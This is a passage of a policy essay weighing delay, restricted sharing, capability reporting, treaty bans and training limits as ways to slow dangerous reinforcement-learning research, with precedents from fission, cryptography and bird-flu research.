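Delay is easy to understand and to check afterwards. In the acceleration formula, postponing publication by *D* months saves *p* × *D* × *w* months, if *D* is no longer than *T*. For the invented training recipe, a three-month delay saves 0.9 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.54 months, or about 16 days. Whittlestone and Ovadya compare delay to practice in computer security, where it gives defenders time to prepare. A software company can usually write a patch within three months, but nobody can count on having a safeguard for a new kind of agent by then. Authors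 could instead wait to publish until a safeguard is ready, but they would need a fallback date in case it never was.

The last option is to share the result only with vetted readers, as AI companies did with discoveries about encryption in late 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

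The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the joint statement did not name the affected systems or set out technical requirements. These omissions caused confusion. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, cites experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Outsiders had to decide how worried to be without seeing what the agencies had seen.

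Even so, the readers of the encryption findings could act on them, and could tell everyone else what to install without explaining why. Readers of an RL method could do less. A government agency that learned of a better way to train long-term planners could test the resulting agents or ask companies not to use the method, but it would have no replacement to recommend. Choosing the readers would also be contentious. Zhang and colleagues' respondents put most trust in scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, which scored above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Respondents who worked in the United States gave the US military 0.73.

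### Reporting the level reached

A developer can also say how far it has got without saying how. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave figures for how well its models predict text before RL or any other later training. The measure is log-perplexity:

$$\ell=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

*N* is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen, and *P* is the probability it gave to the actual next token. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI used its own code as the text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the first model to produce a run of groundbreaking mathematical results scored about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

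Outsiders could learn a lot from these numbers. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when scores reach 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years on the old trend and less than five months on the new one. A government could plan around that difference without knowing anything about OpenAI's training methods.

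Pachocki acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but says the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that leading laboratories normally treat such data as trade secrets, and that no other laboratory's figures were available. Rivals can learn from the figures that further gains in prediction are possible and seem worthwhile. The o1 announcement gave competitors a similar signal about RL, and they went looking for the method. Reporting the figures therefore still causes some acceleration, although it leaves rivals with much more work than publishing a recipe would.

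The measure has a serious gap for RL, because a company could make a far more capable agent and report almost the same score. Pachocki notes that long chains of thought greatly increase what a model can do without improving its score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports this objection from Microsoft's head of AI.

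Measuring what agents accomplish would also capture the effects of RL. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These figures combine the effects of every stage of training, so little can be learned from them about any one stage. OpenAI wants governments to make this kind of reporting compulsory. Until they do, each company chooses its own tasks and scores its own agents. OpenAI (2026) says it will balance transparency against protecting security and proprietary information.

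### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

Researchers might not keep to any of these arrangements, which is a separate problem. Other fields have tried withholding research. In early 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms can split, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction would be possible if each split released more than one neutron. He asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish measurements of how many neutrons were released. Enrico Fermi at first thought this unnecessary but went along with it, and several other physicists also agreed to withhold their results.

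Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. He replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, since the American press had already reported related work. Szilard's and Fermi's groups then published their own measurements in mid-April. A week later Joliot-Curie's group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split, which was too high but pointed to the right conclusion. Two days after that, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. They might well have written anyway, because German scientists had already published the discovery of fission.

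Restraint worked better once war began in Europe. In 1940 Gregory Breit, an American physicist, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The *Physical Review* still printed a paper on element 93 that June, and British scientists protested. After that, the important American results disappeared from the journals. Authors kept their claim to priority because the journals recorded when they received each paper. The *Physical Review* received a report on element 94, plutonium, in January 1941 and published it in 1946 with the original date of receipt.

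Withholding one result may have hindered the German nuclear project. Fermi and Szilard had found that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, but they did not publish the finding. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite in 1941 and got a discouraging result, probably because of impurities, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was much harder to get. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the project. Secrecy also gave the Soviets a clue to the American bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

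Nuclear physics in 1939 was such a small field that Szilard could write to most of the people who mattered, and one refusal still ended the first agreement. To build a bomb, physicists who had the published results also needed uranium and enormous plants to separate its isotopes or make plutonium. The nearest equivalent in RL is a large stock of AI chips. Chips are scarce at the frontier, but companies sell them in huge numbers for ordinary purposes, and a researcher can test many RL ideas on just a few. A trained agent is also easy to copy, while each bomb needs its own fissile material.

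### Cryptography papers in the 1980s

Cryptography resembles RL more closely, because using a published result takes only a computer. University researchers began making major discoveries about codes in the 1970s, and the NSA worried that their papers would help foreign governments protect their own messages. In 1981 a study group with members from universities and the agency recommended a voluntary system in which authors could send manuscripts to the NSA, which would ask for changes if it saw a danger, and could refuse to make them.

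Many cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA for review, and some ignored the system. George Davida, a computer scientist in the study group, dissented from its report because he thought even voluntary restraint would harm research. The system lasted for years, partly because the NSA asked for few changes, so authors lost little by cooperating.

Withholding failed in one case where the NSA requested it. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast encryption in software. Someone who had a copy passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, who posted it on the internet. The government then had no practical way to make the paper secret again, and its request had probably made more people interested in reading it.

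The NSA did secret research of its own, so it could recognise which public papers came close to something important. No university review board for RL would have that advantage. The frontier developers have the knowledge to tell an author that a method is dangerous, but they would learn the method by reviewing it and might want to use it themselves.

### Bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012

Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each led a team that altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The journals delayed the papers while governments considered how to give the details to scientists who needed them.

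In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which ended up lasting about a year. The agreement to leave out details ended sooner. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, because knowing the mutations could help people monitor wild viruses and nobody had a workable way to share the details selectively. The American board then reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were published in full by the end of June.

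The influenza episode suggests that a distribution system for partial release should be set up in advance. If a university invents a dangerous RL method next year and wants to share it only with safety researchers, somebody will have to decide who qualifies, who stores the details and what happens after a leak. Trying to settle these matters for influenza research in a few weeks, with journalists asking questions, went badly.

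Influenza researchers also faced more outside control than RL researchers do. Repeating the experiments required a live virus, animals and a secure laboratory, and the US government had helped pay for the work. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it. Publishing also had a more immediate benefit, since health agencies could compare the list of mutations with samples from birds.

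### Where a rule would draw the line

All the precedents concerned results that experts could recognise as dangerous. A rule for general RL would have to separate dangerous methods from useful ones that look almost the same. PPO has trained simulated robots, game players and language models, so a rule that named the algorithm would cover all these uses. A rule about research aims would do little better, because even a household robot has to plan several steps ahead in homes it has never seen, which is a general RL problem.

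A threshold based on computing power is easier to apply. It would cover studies like ScaleRL and exempt small robotics projects. But it would miss ideas proved on paper or tested on a small model, and those ideas may take others the longest to find.

Reviewers would make many mistakes even with a good definition. Suppose researchers write 10,000 RL papers in a year, ten of which are dangerous, and reviewers flag 90% of the dangerous papers and 5% of the harmless ones. They would flag nine dangerous papers and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than one in fifty flagged papers would be dangerous. Reviewing only papers that report unusually large advances in planning or in learning after deployment would reduce false alarms, but it would also give authors a reason to understate their advances.

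### Who could enforce it

Authors usually post a paper online before a conference decides whether to accept it, so rejection would take away some of the credit without keeping the result secret. Conferences could change incentives more effectively by crediting withheld results, as physics journals did in the 1940s by recording the date they received each withheld paper. A programme committee could review the full paper in confidence, publish the abstract, and release the rest later.

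Funders can attach conditions to grants, but a US policy that President Reagan adopted in 1985 holds that the results of federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify work it needs to keep secret. A government could make an exception for general RL, but the exception would mainly affect universities. Frontier developers fund their own research and already keep much of it private for commercial reasons.

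Export rules have a similar gap. US rules generally exclude published information and basic research that its authors intend to publish. In January 2025 the US government introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted weights that developers had released openly. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Dutch case shows that a government can treat a manuscript as an export, though the courts spent years on whether the demand was lawful.

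American free-speech law would make a general ban difficult. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. The government could rely on a law that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment somebody produces it, and no such law covers RL. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that a cryptographer's source code was protected speech, though it later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In 2000 another appeals court also held that source code is protected speech. A court might still accept a narrow restriction if the government could show a specific and serious danger, but that would be hard to show for a theorem nobody has used.

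An American rule would not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing R1. If only one country's researchers withhold their work, researchers elsewhere will find some of the same results and get the credit for them.

### Limits on research in a treaty

MIRI's technical governance team tried to solve that problem in November 2025 with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a group of countries in limiting both the size of training runs and the research itself. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and additional training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup>. If each chip performed 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the 100,000 GPU-hours of RL used to train R1-Zero would come to about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations,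 slightly over the limit on additional training.

The draft restricts research because a limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, after five years a run at the limit could achieve what takes 32 times as much computation today. The treaty would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. This would almost certainly include research on more efficient RL training. It is less clear whether it would include a proof about pessimistic agents, since the proof makes an agent safer and may also make it more useful.

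The draft's ban on research goes well beyond withholding, since it would forbid the work even in private. Inspectors would also find it much harder to verify than the limits on training, because a large training run needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity, while a new learning rule may need only a whiteboard and a small test. The draft proposes several kinds of verification alongside legal bans, but a government that secretly continued theoretical research would have little physical evidence to conceal.

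### Limiting training and leaving publication free

The best-known proposals of 2026 would restrict developers and leave authors alone. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists five:

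1. Companies would have to assess risks before training or using an advanced model, even internally.
2. Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models and could block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor.
5. Regulators could stop the training or use of models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

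None of the five restricts what a researcher may publish, and neither does Pachocki's proposal. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other figures, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. He hasn't proposed a number or a date for the limit.

Rules like these apply directly to the companies most likely to build a dangerous agent, and they cover methods the companies discovered themselves, which outsiders can't keep from them. They also change the case for withholding, in a way that depends on what they limit. If they limit capability, a company that reads a new RL paper may reach the limit sooner, but it then has to stop. Earlier access would bring dangerous agents forward by very little, so *w* would be close to zero while the limit held. If they limit computing power, the same paper would let the company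 build a more capable agent without breaking the rule. Pachocki's measure falls between the two, because it would reflect better pretraining but not better RL.

Voluntary limits face the same problem Szilard did, which is that others may not follow them. Anthropic says it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and waits 14 days before using a new model for research on its successor's capabilities. If OpenAI and Google don't wait as well, another company may build dangerous agents just as soon. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that a company that races to set a good example also encourages its rivals to race.

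Others think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

Even under an agreement to limit training, one reason to withhold RL methods would remain. Researchers would keep publishing while companies waited at the limit, and a developer outside the agreement could use the accumulated methods immediately. Companies inside it could do the same as soon as the limit rose, which might produce the kind of sudden jump that Christiano feared from secret techniques.
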